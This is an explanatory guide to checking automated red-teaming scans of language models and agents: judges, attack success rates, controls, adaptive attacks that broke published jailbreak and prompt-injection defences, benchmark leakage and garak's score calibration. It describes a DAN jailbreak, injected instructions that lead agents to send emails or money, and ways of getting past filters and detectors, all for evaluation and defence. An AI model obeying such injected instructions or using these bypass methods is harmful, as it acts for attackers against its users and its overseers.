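# How to check a red-teaming scan before trusting a low attack success rate

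## What a red-teaming scan measures and why a low score is ambiguous

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. AI developers adopted the practice from computer security. Their attacks are mostly text, such as a prompt that gets a language model to reveal confidential data, or an instruction hidden in a web page that makes an AI agent send an unauthorized email. A red-teaming scan is a program that automatically sends many such inputs to an AI system, scores each response, and reports how often the attacks succeeded. The system being tested, called the target, includes the model and any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and filters around it.

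The result is usually a single percentage. A low one may mean that the model resists attacks, but it can also come from weak attacks, attacks that never reached the model, or successes that the scoring missed.

### The parts of a scan

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four widely used scanners and finds that they all share the same basic design. An attacker supplies prompts, the target answers, a judge decides whether each attack succeeded, and the scanner compiles the verdicts into a report.

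One of the four is garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia. Suppose garak sends a model an old jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model drop its rules) that tells it to play "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the module that holds the prompt wraps it in a record, the "attempt", and passes it to the target. The target's response goes into the same record. A "detector", garak's word for a judge, then searches the response for one sign of failure, here the marker "DAN" in square brackets. If the response opens with the marker and "Sure, I can help you with that", the detector registers a hit, meaning the attack worked. If the response is "I cannot assist with that request", it registers a pass. An evaluator then totals the hits and passes for the report.

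If the target gives the forbidden help but leaves out the marker, the detector finds nothing and the scan records the attempt as a pass. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes such cases as scenarios the detector does not currently cover.

The DAN prompt was written in advance, and every target gets the same words. Other scanners have an attacking model write the prompts during the scan. Brokman and colleagues explain that in Microsoft's PyRIT, the attacking model can hold a conversation with the target while a judge model reads each reply, continuing until the attack succeeds or meets a stopping rule. A fixed list of prompts is easy to repeat on another target. An attacking model, unlike a fixed list, can react to a refusal, but it is also one more component that may break.

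Judges differ in a similar way. A string-matching judge checks for set words or patterns, such as a marker, or for the absence of refusal phrases. A model judge is a language model that follows written instructions to give the response a verdict or a score. The two can disagree about simple cases. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A judge that looks for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as a success. A human reader may well decide that the joke is harmless. Model judges can count it as a success or a failure, depending on whether their instructions cover misinformation.

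A judge may fail to distinguish whether the model did what the prompt asked from whether the output could cause harm. Few researchers specify in their own words which they mean. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. When Wan's team ran eight judges on the same outputs from one attack, the reported attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

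### Attack success rate and pass rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met, given a stated number of attempts per goal. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as a guide to building a phishing site, and one goal may take many differently worded prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks rather than goals. The number of attempts has to be part of the definition because a goal is easier to meet in fifty tries than in one.

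*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) instead divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts, and confirms a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges vote for it. Across two families of attack, 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 succeeded by this measure. The share of goals that a persistent attacker could reach against the same model may be much higher.

The pass rate is the share of cases in which the judge found no success, so it and the attack success rate add up to 100%. In a sample run in garak's *Reading the results*, two keyword judges checked the same 20 outputs from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for different classes of profanity. All 20 outputs passed one judge, and 17 passed the other, for a pass rate of 85% and an attack success rate of 15%. Some reports give both rates, so a reader needs to check which one a figure refers to. According to garak's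 *Reporting*, the summary section of a garak report holds a pass rate in one field and hit rates in another.

### Why no successes prove little

One genuine success shows that a weakness exists, though not how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It requires no statistics, only a transcript and someone to read it in case the judge was wrong.

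A scan with no successes doesn't prove that the target is safe, partly because the scan only samples possible attacks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will all fail about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

Attackers also miss known weaknesses. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) put three vulnerable services on a server and had four language models attack it 100 times each. The most successful model broke all three services in 85 runs, and the least successful did so in 25. A tester who ran the least successful model once would most likely have missed at least one of the three vulnerabilities.

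And then there is everything that can go wrong between the attack and the report.

### Five stages between an attack and the score

A scan counts an attack as a success only if five things happen in order: the attack reaches the target's environment, the target reads it, the target complies, the target completes the action, and the judge recognises the result. If any step fails, the attack looks the same in the final percentage as one the target refused.

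Attacks can go undelivered for reasons such as expired credentials, a crashed target, or an attacking model that refuses to take part. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation of an open-source toolkit for building agents, treats such attacks as "errored" and leaves them out of the rate. In its example, three of five attacks succeed and a sixth errors, which gives 60%. Counting the errored attack as a defence would have given 50%. Code that processes the results can still miscount errored attacks as defences, because the field named "passed" is "True" for every one of them. Erdem made a similar mistake in an early draft, which recorded a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the attacking models. An audit of the logs later showed that all of the supposed refusals were overload errors from the provider's servers.

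Whether the target reads the attack matters much more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot reads whatever the user types, but in indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, file or tool output that the agent may not open. Rashidi (*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, 2026) tested how the instruction's position affects attack success on 20 office tasks, each solvable in three tool calls, by placing it in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate was 60% at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and 0% at the fourth and fifth.

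The 0% rates at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence of resistance, because the agent usually finished its task before it reached the instruction. This happened in 16 of 20 trials at the fourth position and 19 of 20 at the fifth, so the 0% at the fifth rests on a single trial in which the agent read the attack. The success rate also fell from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second, but most of that drop disappears when we count only the trials in which the agent reached the instruction. It obeyed in 12 of those 18 trials (67%) at the first position and 4 of 7 (57%) at the second. These percentages are weak evidence about current agents because the samples are tiny and the model is old, but the same correction applies to scans of any agent.

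An agent can start to carry out an attacker's instructions without completing them. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money to the attacker's account but uses the wrong subject line. The official check in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, records no success because it requires the attacker's goal in full, even though the money has been sent. Studies count such cases differently. *ASPI* (2026) counts partial compliance as a success. *SIR* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, counts an attack as successful only when the agent executes the malicious command while still pursuing the user's own task.

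*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which covers 14,560 agent runs and uses two judges, shows how much this choice affects the results. The two judges gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0% and 7.3%. Under the first judge, 68.4% of runs ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the attacker's text reached the model, but the run did not meet the criterion for even partial success. A report that gave only the 5.6% would not distinguish between these two groups.

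Recognition is the judge's job, and judges miss real successes often enough to matter.

### A worked example

Each stage has its own rate, which applies only to attacks that got through the stage before. Multiplying the five rates gives the reported attack success rate, as long as the judge never counts a failed attack as a success. The numbers here are invented and describe a scan of 10,000 attacks with one attempt per goal.

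| Stage | Rate among attacks that passed the stage before | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The attack reaches the target's environment | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| The target reads it | 0.5 | 4,500 |
| The target complies | 0.4 | 1,800 |
| The target completes the action | 0.1 | 180 |
| The judge recognises the result | 0.6 | 108 |

The scan reports 108 successes in 10,000, or 1.1%. Yet the target complied with 40% of the attacks it read.

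You can't tell this from the 1.1% alone. A scan in which every other stage worked perfectly would report the same figure if the target refused almost 99% of the attacks it read. The difference matters when the developer of the first system switches to a more capable model. If the new model completes 90% of the actions it begins and nothing else changes, the reported rate rises to 9.7%, even though the target is just as willing to obey an attacker as before.

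The judge's false alarms also affect the reported rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of true successes that the judge recognises (its sensitivity), and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In the example, α is 0.018, since 180 attacks truly succeeded, and TPR is 0.6. With an FPR of zero, the formula gives the 1.1%. With an FPR of only 1%, it gives 2.1%, and nearly half of the reported successes are false. Missed successes lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it, so a rate that looks about right may result from the two errors offsetting each other.

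A tester can separate the stages by logging each one, as Rashidi did, or by forcing an early stage to succeed and measuring the next. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) uses the second method on OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Some of the paper's attacks must first plant false information in the agent's files and then trigger a harmful action. Because the planting did not always work, the researchers ran separate tests with the false information already in place to measure the harmful action by itself.

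### Controls and comparisons

When the logs do not separate the stages, a tester can still run cases whose answer is known in advance.

A positive control is a target or response known to contain the failure being tested for, which a working scan must flag. If the scan misses it, a low attack success rate on other targets is not evidence that they are safe. Erdem's vulnerable server could be used as a positive control.

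A negative control is a target or response known not to have the failure, so a working scan must not flag it. Rashidi ran each of the 20 tasks once without a malicious instruction, and the judge flagged no successful attacks.

A reference target is another system that goes through the same scan to provide a score for comparison. garak's reports use a pool of reference targets and express a target's result as its distance from the average of recently tested models. Reference targets are needed because raw scores from different attack modules have no common scale, and garak's *FAQ* states that they can't be meaningfully compared with each other.

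A benign twin is a harmless task that needs the same steps and tools as the attacker's task. For example, if the attacker wants a file emailed to himself, the benign twin might be emailing it to a colleague. If the agent cannot complete the harmless version, its failure to complete the attack is not evidence of resistance. The test itself may also cause the failure. In *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, specialised agents finished fewer harmless tasks than general models adapted to the job. The likely cause was the test's ten-step limit, since the specialised agents used a step for every click or drag while the others could combine several actions in one step. Such a limit can also stop an attack before the agent completes it.

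## Defences that looked robust because the test attacks were weak

Even if an attack reaches the target and the judge scores it correctly, a low success rate means little if the attack was too weak to break anything. Researchers working on image classifiers had this problem before language models were widely used. They kept publishing defences that resisted every attack in the original paper but failed against better ones, so some of them began testing the attacks too.

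### Adversarial examples and the sanity tests of 2019

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier return the wrong label. Usually the attacker may change the picture only a little, so that a person would still recognise what it shows. Researchers call the limit on this change the perturbation budget and write it as ε. Under one common rule, no pixel may change by more than ε.

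To test a defence, its developers run a program that searches the permitted changes to a picture for one that flips the label. If the search fails, either no such change exists or the program missed it. A few hundred or thousand sample pictures are enough to measure ordinary accuracy, but robustness depends on the worst input, which a sample will probably not contain.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list sanity tests for the attack. Each one checks something that should hold if the attack works:

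- A larger budget raises the success rate. An attacker with a large budget can still make every small change, so a rate that falls as ε grows points to a faulty attack.
- With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds, if only by swapping in a picture of something else.
- An attack that takes many small steps does better than one that takes a single step.
- An attacker who can see inside the model does at least as well as one who sees only its answers.
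- Doubling the number of search steps finds nothing new. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- Random search finds nothing that the attack missed. The paper suggests trying a few hundred thousand random changes on a hundred or so pictures.

An attacker who can see inside the model normally follows its gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel to make the wrong label more likely. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, a problem researchers call gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradients then fails, while a cruder one that only tries inputs and observes the model's outputs may succeed.

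Some of these tests also apply to red-teaming scans. For example, more attempts per goal should never lower the share of goals met at least once. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the system with the defence removed. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is stopping it.

Such tests catch attacks that are plainly broken but can miss a mediocre attack, whose success rate may rise steadily to 100% as the budget grows and still be far too low at the budget that matters. According to the paper, its own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

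### The binarization test

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) used a positive control to test attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modified each defended classifier so that an adversarial example had to exist, then checked whether the original attack could find it.

The test uses the fact that most image classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, the readout, turns the features into a label. The binarization test keeps the extractor and replaces the readout with one that has only two labels, hence the name. For each picture, the tester does the following:

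1. Make two sets of slightly altered copies. The "inner" copies stay well within the budget, closer to the original than some fraction of ε. The "boundary" copies lie at a distance of exactly ε, the furthest an attacker may go.
2. Run all the copies through the unchanged feature extractor and record their features.
3. Train a new readout on those features to give the original and the inner copies one label and the boundary copies the other. If the readout cannot separate the two sets perfectly, skip this picture.
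4. Join the old extractor to the new readout. Every boundary copy is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label from the original.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this new classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
6. Try random changes to the same picture, about as many as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

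The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. Since an adversarial example exists for every picture, a good attack should score close to 1, and the paper sets the pass mark at 0.95.

Keeping the extractor matters because whatever hinders the attack on the original defence, such as useless gradients, often comes from those layers and so will also hinder the attack in the test. The researchers also scale the new readout's outputs to the same range as the old one's, since some weak attacks fail just because a model's outputs are very large or very small.

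Step 6 measures how hard the test is. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, the planted examples were too easy to find, and a high score doesn't show that the attack is strong. The tester can make the test harder by adding inner copies or by moving the readout's dividing line closer to the boundary copies, but beyond some point even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack scores almost perfectly. The attack passes only if it reaches that score and succeeds far more often than random changes do.

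#### Defences with detectors

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, so an attack has to both change the label and get past the detector. In the regular version of the test, the tester uses only boundary copies that the detector accepts, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists.

The detector's developers tuned it for the original classification task, so it may reject almost nothing on the new two-label task. Even an attack that ignores the detector could then pass.

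The inverted test closes the loophole. The tester plants boundary copies that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find a picture that the detector would normally flag. An attack that doesn't account for the detector will usually fail to find one. An attack must pass both the regular and inverted tests to pass overall.

### Eleven of thirteen evaluations failed

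Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, so the test was right to flag their evaluations. Nobody had broken the other two, and Zimmermann and colleagues examined them more closely.

In the first, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of pictures. A bug in the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack, which made the attack less effective. Zimmermann's team fixed the bug and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to a perfect 1.0, and the share of pictures the defended classifier still labelled correctly under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

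The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector that the original attack did not target. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

An attack that fails the test has missed a positive control, so the original result no longer counts as evidence of robustness. The defence may still be robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to a mathematical proof with a mistake in it. The theorem may be true, but the reader has no reason yet to believe it.

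The test also doesn't matter when an attack succeeds. By the end of the study, improved attacks had broken all 13 defences, though four of those attacks were still weak enough to score below the pass mark.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Both evaluations that passed were flawed. In one, the attack tried to move the classifier away from its predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test cannot catch this bug because its two-label classifier always labels the starting picture correctly. In the other, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test any harder.

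The planted examples may be easier to find than those in the original defence, so an attack that finds the planted ones can still miss the others.

The test caught 11 of 13 flawed evaluations, a sensitivity of 85%. It is less clear how often the test would wrongly fail a sound evaluation, because all 13 original evaluations were flawed.

### Human attackers retest language-model defences

Language model defences have a similar history. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, retested four of them for Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. All four were modified versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The attacks tried to make the models comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

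Experienced red-teamers talked to each model through an ordinary chat interface, without access to its internals, and each had at most 30 minutes per goal. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, another person and a judge model (GPT-4o) all accepted it. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on the three defences they could download, and counted a goal as met if any of the six succeeded.

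| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (from its developers' own paper) | 70.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, human attackers had success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates. This is true of CYGNET, and of LAT if we count only the best single automated attack (5.8%) instead of all six together. It isn't true of RR, where the human success rate was about 52%, or of DERTA, which the automated attacks had already broken on two-thirds of the goals.

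CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but human attackers broke it more often. Li and colleagues caution against directly comparing CYGNET's automated and human figures, because they may have used a different system prompt from its developers. Even so, a buyer who relied on the automated scores could easily have picked the defence that was easier for a person to jailbreak.

The study doesn't isolate why the humans did so much better. They could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks sent a single message, and about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Two or three people also attempted some of the goals, so a little of the gap may come from repetition. However, two of the automated attacks could read the model's weights, which the humans could not. Li and colleagues say that the study does not show human red teaming to be superior.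 The single-message attacks still covered only a small part of what an ordinary chatbot user could do.

The researchers also tested a model whose developers had tried to make it forget hazardous biology. Humans recovered the information for 51.2% of 43 questions, while the automated attacks combined recovered it for 25.6%. The human attackers had no time limit per question, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

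### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The automated attacks in the Scale study ran with their default settings. They searched for prompts that worked on each model, but nobody adjusted them to the defence being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker considers how the defence works and what it might overlook, then adjusts the attack accordingly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences in this way. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers had four kinds of attacker available: a program that followed the model's gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, a search program that kept and varied its most promising attempts, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For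 each defence, they picked the automated method that seemed most likely to work.

| What the defence does | Success rate of the best automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Adds protective wording to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filters the model's inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
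| Uses a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign, because both sets of results come from the same benchmark, AgentDojo. With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. All three defences would have looked robust in a scan built on those fixed attacks.

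Against MELON, the search program reached a 76% attack success rate with no information about the defence and 95% with a full description of it. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped a little, but most of the attacks would still have worked.

The human attackers broke every defence they tried. On a subset of scenarios where the paper compares them with the search program, the program succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively in 100%. A scenario counted as a human success if anyone in a large group broke it, so we can infer little from the 100% about what one attacker could do. But for a company whose product is open to millions of people, the best attacker in a large group may be the relevant one.

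The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Optimisation can produce attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful even though they failed against the target, so without that check some of the high success rates could have been false.

#### What the higher rates mean

A rate above 90% under these conditions does not predict the rate in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. They put no tight limit on computing power, and in the tests of filters the search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Many real attackers would have neither advantage.

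The usual justification for assuming such a strong attacker is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 19th-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and a patient attacker can often infer them. Carlini and colleagues adopt the principle, but they count a defence as broken only if the retest stays within its threat model, meaning the goals, knowledge and abilities that the developers assumed an attacker would have. Someone who uses a method the developers explicitly excluded may learn something useful, but hasn't refuted their claims.

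Researchers disagree about whether a successful retest shows that the original result was wrong. Carlini and colleagues think it does. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy for a defence and later work reduced it to 80%, they hold that the original result was wrong and that 80% is the figure to report. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), by contrast, retests several published jailbreak defences against an attacker who knows each one, and describes this as a harder test than any of them originally faced, "not a correction of the original papers".

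Both views can be right, depending on what the original paper claimed. Finding a prompt that works disproves the claim that a model resists jailbreaks, but not the claim that 500 particular prompts failed. Scan reports often present evidence for the narrower claim but word their summary like the broader one.

#### Later results

By 2026, researchers had largely accepted the case for adaptive testing. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a prerequisite for credible safety claims. The original evaluation of Circuit Breakers used the right kind of attack but too weak a version of it. In a retest cited by *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and reached a 100% success rate on both released models.

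Some defences do hold up against stronger attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model rather than relying on the model to recognise attacks. The attack success rate was 4.2% with the ordinary attack and 2.6% with the adaptive one. This is encouraging because an agent that tries to follow a malicious instruction does no harm if it lacks permission to carry it out.

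But the 2019 sanity tests are a reason for caution, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the ordinary attack. An adaptive attack that does worse may therefore be a poor one. The difference could also be noise, since the paper reports a sample size of three. It describes its results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

An evaluation can also mislead when the attack is strong. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit depended on what text the researchers let it read during scoring. With the same attack, prompts, guardrail and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions with one choice of text and in none with another. An adaptive attack would not have revealed the problem, because it came from the text the researchers gave the guardrail.

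### When test prompts leak into training

A fixed list of attacks is also weak because developers can train on it. If the prompts are public, a model may learn to refuse those prompts, or similar ones, without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. A scan that uses the same list will then overestimate the model's robustness.

This can happen without cheating, because safety training needs examples of harmful requests and the public benchmarks are a convenient source. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke include three that train the model on examples of attacks and one, RPO, that uses known attacks to tune a protective prompt. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Image researchers had already learned this, and Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence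 only with the attacks used to train it.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found traces of such leakage in several models. HarmBench supplies a target phrase for each harmful request, the opening that an attack should try to get from the model. Almost all of these phrases begin with "Sure, here". Some automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model start its answer with the target phrase, in the hope that it will then carry on and help.

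The researchers took a harmless request for a blog post about training a language model with a popular software library, and measured the probability that various models assigned to an answer beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". An ordinary helpful model might well begin that way, but several models with extra safety training, including the Circuit Breakers model, assigned the phrase an extremely low probability. This is probably because their training data contained harmful requests followed by similar openings, and the models learned to avoid the wording even when the request was harmless.

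A scan can be misleading if its attack tries to force the words "Sure, here's" from a model that is unlikely to begin that way. The attack will have a low success rate, but the model might still give the harmful answer if it could begin with different words. Researchers have found that attacks work better when the target phrase is one that the particular model would naturally use.

The experiment shows that safety training left a mark that matches the format of a public benchmark, and that some attacks depend on that exact format. This is indirect evidence of leakage, because the experiment used one harmless prompt and measured the probability of one phrase. A direct test would compare attack success on prompts that the models had seen in training with success on new ones.

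Beyer and colleagues propose separate sets of prompts for training and testing, with new test prompts released regularly, perhaps every quarter. New prompts solve only part of the problem. They may be just as weak as the old ones, and if they come with the same "Sure, here" targets, a model that avoids the phrase will still resist the attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends both held-out attacks, which show whether the defence generalises, and adaptive attacks, which show whether it has only moved the weakness somewhere else.

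A reader of a scan report can ask where the prompts came from and when they became public. If the prompts are older than the model, the developer should be able to say whether they were in its training data.

### Planting a weakness in a language model

The binarization test does not transfer directly to language models. It needs a budget ε that defines which inputs are allowed, and text has no agreed equivalent. It also needs a classifier whose last layer the tester can replace without fundamentally changing the task. Zimmermann and colleagues expected such difficulties and advise developers of unusual defences to design their own version of the test.

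*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested attacks on problems known to have a solution. Existing attacks had little success at making chat models produce harmful text, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models were robust or the attacks were too weak. They limited the search to a set of prompts small enough to try in full. For example, if an attacker may use only two words from a list of 1,000, there are a million possible prompts. The researchers tried prompts one after another and found some that made the model produce a certain rare piece of text. They then gave the attack the same set of prompts and the same goal. Since a solution existed, an attack that found none was too weak.

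This test measures how well an attack searches. It doesn't measure whether the attack can overcome a model's training to refuse, because the model had not learned to withhold the rare text. It also provides little evidence about human attackers, who don't search through word combinations.

A closer equivalent would be to plant a weakness in the defence. If the target has a filter, the tester could secretly exempt one topic or style of writing from it and see whether the scan finds the gap. If the defence is in the model, the tester could train a copy to stop refusing under some condition, as researchers who study audits train models to misbehave in a known way.

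It is hard to choose the condition that triggers a planted weakness. If the model drops its refusals only when the prompt contains a random 20-character password, no attacker could be expected to guess it, so a miss doesn't show that the scan is weak. Almost any scan will pass if the model drops them whenever the user says "please". A useful condition is between these extremes, and the random-search comparison from the binarization test can help to find one. The tester could send as many simple rewordings of the request as the scan has attempts, and keep only the weaknesses that the rewordings usually miss.

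Training a copy to plant a weakness may also introduce others that the original doesn't have, and the scan might break the copy through one of those instead. The binarization test largely avoids this by changing only the last layer.

An option that takes less work is to run the scan again with the defence switched off, or on a weak comparison system. A success there shows that the attack works on an undefended model, but not that it can get past the defence. An attack that was not designed to get past the filter would still pass this check, just as an attack that was not designed to evade the detector could pass the regular version of the binarization test.

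### The objection that no attacker can prove robustness

All of these checks improve the attacker, but even the best attacker tries only some of the possible attacks, so it cannot prove a defence robust. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

For image classifiers, some methods can prove that no change smaller than ε will flip the label of a given picture. But as Carlini and colleagues explain, the proof covers only the pictures that the tester checked. At the time, such proofs also took too much computation for most networks, and the defences that allowed them were often much weaker by ordinary estimates than the best defences without a proof. For language models, there is not even an agreed statement to prove. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to define the difficulty of a jailbreak,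 and that most of them settle for looking for usable ones in a reasonable time.

The objection rules out the claim that a system is robust against everyone, but not narrower claims, such as that attackers who had a certain level of access, knew how the defence worked and spent 200 hours on it found no way through. Someone could disprove that claim by succeeding under the same conditions. If the same attackers also found eight of ten planted weaknesses, a reader has some idea of how much weight to give their failure.

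Narrow claims can matter in practice, since a defence that takes an expert a week to break will stop people who copy a prompt from the internet. Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tested. But they argue that if a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, nobody should call it secure on the grounds that attacks need too much computing power.

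## Choosing comparison targets for a scanner

A planted weakness tests the attack, but to interpret the score, a reader also needs other systems' scores on the same scan. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry for a scan of Mistral-Small-24B, a mid-sized language model, with the scanner garak. On one probe, garak's name for a set of attacks, the model passed all 32 times. The entry gives no other model's score, so a reader can't tell whether this model withstood a difficult attack or passed a probe that nearly every model passes.

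### How garak calibrates its scores

Raw scores from different garak probes are not on the same scale, so a 90% pass rate may be excellent on one probe and poor on another. Garak's developers therefore run the probes on a set of other models, which they call a "bag", and compare each new target's scores with those models' scores.

garak's *Calibration* gives five criteria for choosing the set:

- It needs enough models to give usable results, but few enough to keep the work manageable.
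- The models should be recent, since older ones can give uncompetitive results. Replacing them very often, however, makes it hard to compare one garak run with another.
- They should vary in size. The developers look for models with 1–10 billion, 11–99 billion and at least 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).
- No more than two may come from the same provider.
- The developers prefer models with openly available weights, because these are the easiest to survey.

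The preference for open weights is a matter of convenience, and it could skew the comparison. If closed models resist some probe better than open ones, the reference set's average will be too low, and an ordinary closed model will look impressive beside it. Similarly, if the reference models ran without filters, a product with a filter might beat all of them even though the model inside it is no better than average. garak's developers list the models and their configuration in a file called bag.md, which is worth checking before relying on a relative score.

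garak calculates that relative score, the Z-score, separately for each pair of probe and detector (judge):

1. Run the probe on every model in the set and record the share of outputs that pass the detector.
2. Calculate the mean of these pass rates and their standard deviation, which measures how far the models typically lie from the mean.
3. Subtract the mean from the target's pass rate and divide by the standard deviation.

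A Z-score of +1 means the target's pass rate is one standard deviation above the mean, and a negative score means it is below the mean. garak labels scores between −0.125 and +0.125 "competitive" and treats them as the middle 10% of models.

That percentage assumes that the pass rates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which garak's developers check with the Shapiro-Wilk test. The fit will often be poor on easy probes, because pass rates cannot exceed 100% and the models bunch together just below it. The Z-score still gives the distance from the mean, but it no longer shows what share of models did worse.

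### Two invented examples

Suppose a target passes 97% of the time on a probe where the reference models average 99%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Its Z-score is (0.97 − 0.99) / 0.01 = −2.

This is much worse than average by garak's labels, and the target does fail three times as often as the average model, so someone should read the failures to find out why. The score alone doesn't show that the target is unsafe, because the failures could be working malware or harmless text that the detector misread.

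The gap may also be chance. If the 97% comes from 100 independent outputs, three failed, and a target with a true pass rate of 99% would fail three or more times in about 8% of such scans. According to garak's *analyze*, the function that looks up a Z-score takes the target's score and the names of the probe and detector, but not the number of outputs, so a −2 based on 100 outputs looks the same as one based on 10,000.

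Suppose another target passes 40% of the time on a probe where the reference models average 25%, with a standard deviation of ten points. Its Z-score is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.10 = +1.5. If pass rates are roughly normally distributed, this target does better than about 93% of models, so a buyer who has to choose among them has some reason to prefer it. But 60% of its outputs fail, so the Z-score is not a reason to use it where a successful attack would do serious damage.

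garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). As garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains, the lower of the two becomes the combined grade for that probe and detector. This keeps the second target's good Z-score from hiding its poor pass rate. It also has an odd effect on the first target, whose Z-score falls in the bottom 15% that garak treats as "terrible". If that means a grade of 1, a target that fails 3% of the time can never get a better combined grade than one that fails 60% of the time, as long as they face different probes. A reader who sees only the combined grade cannot tell a weak target from a strong one in even stronger company.

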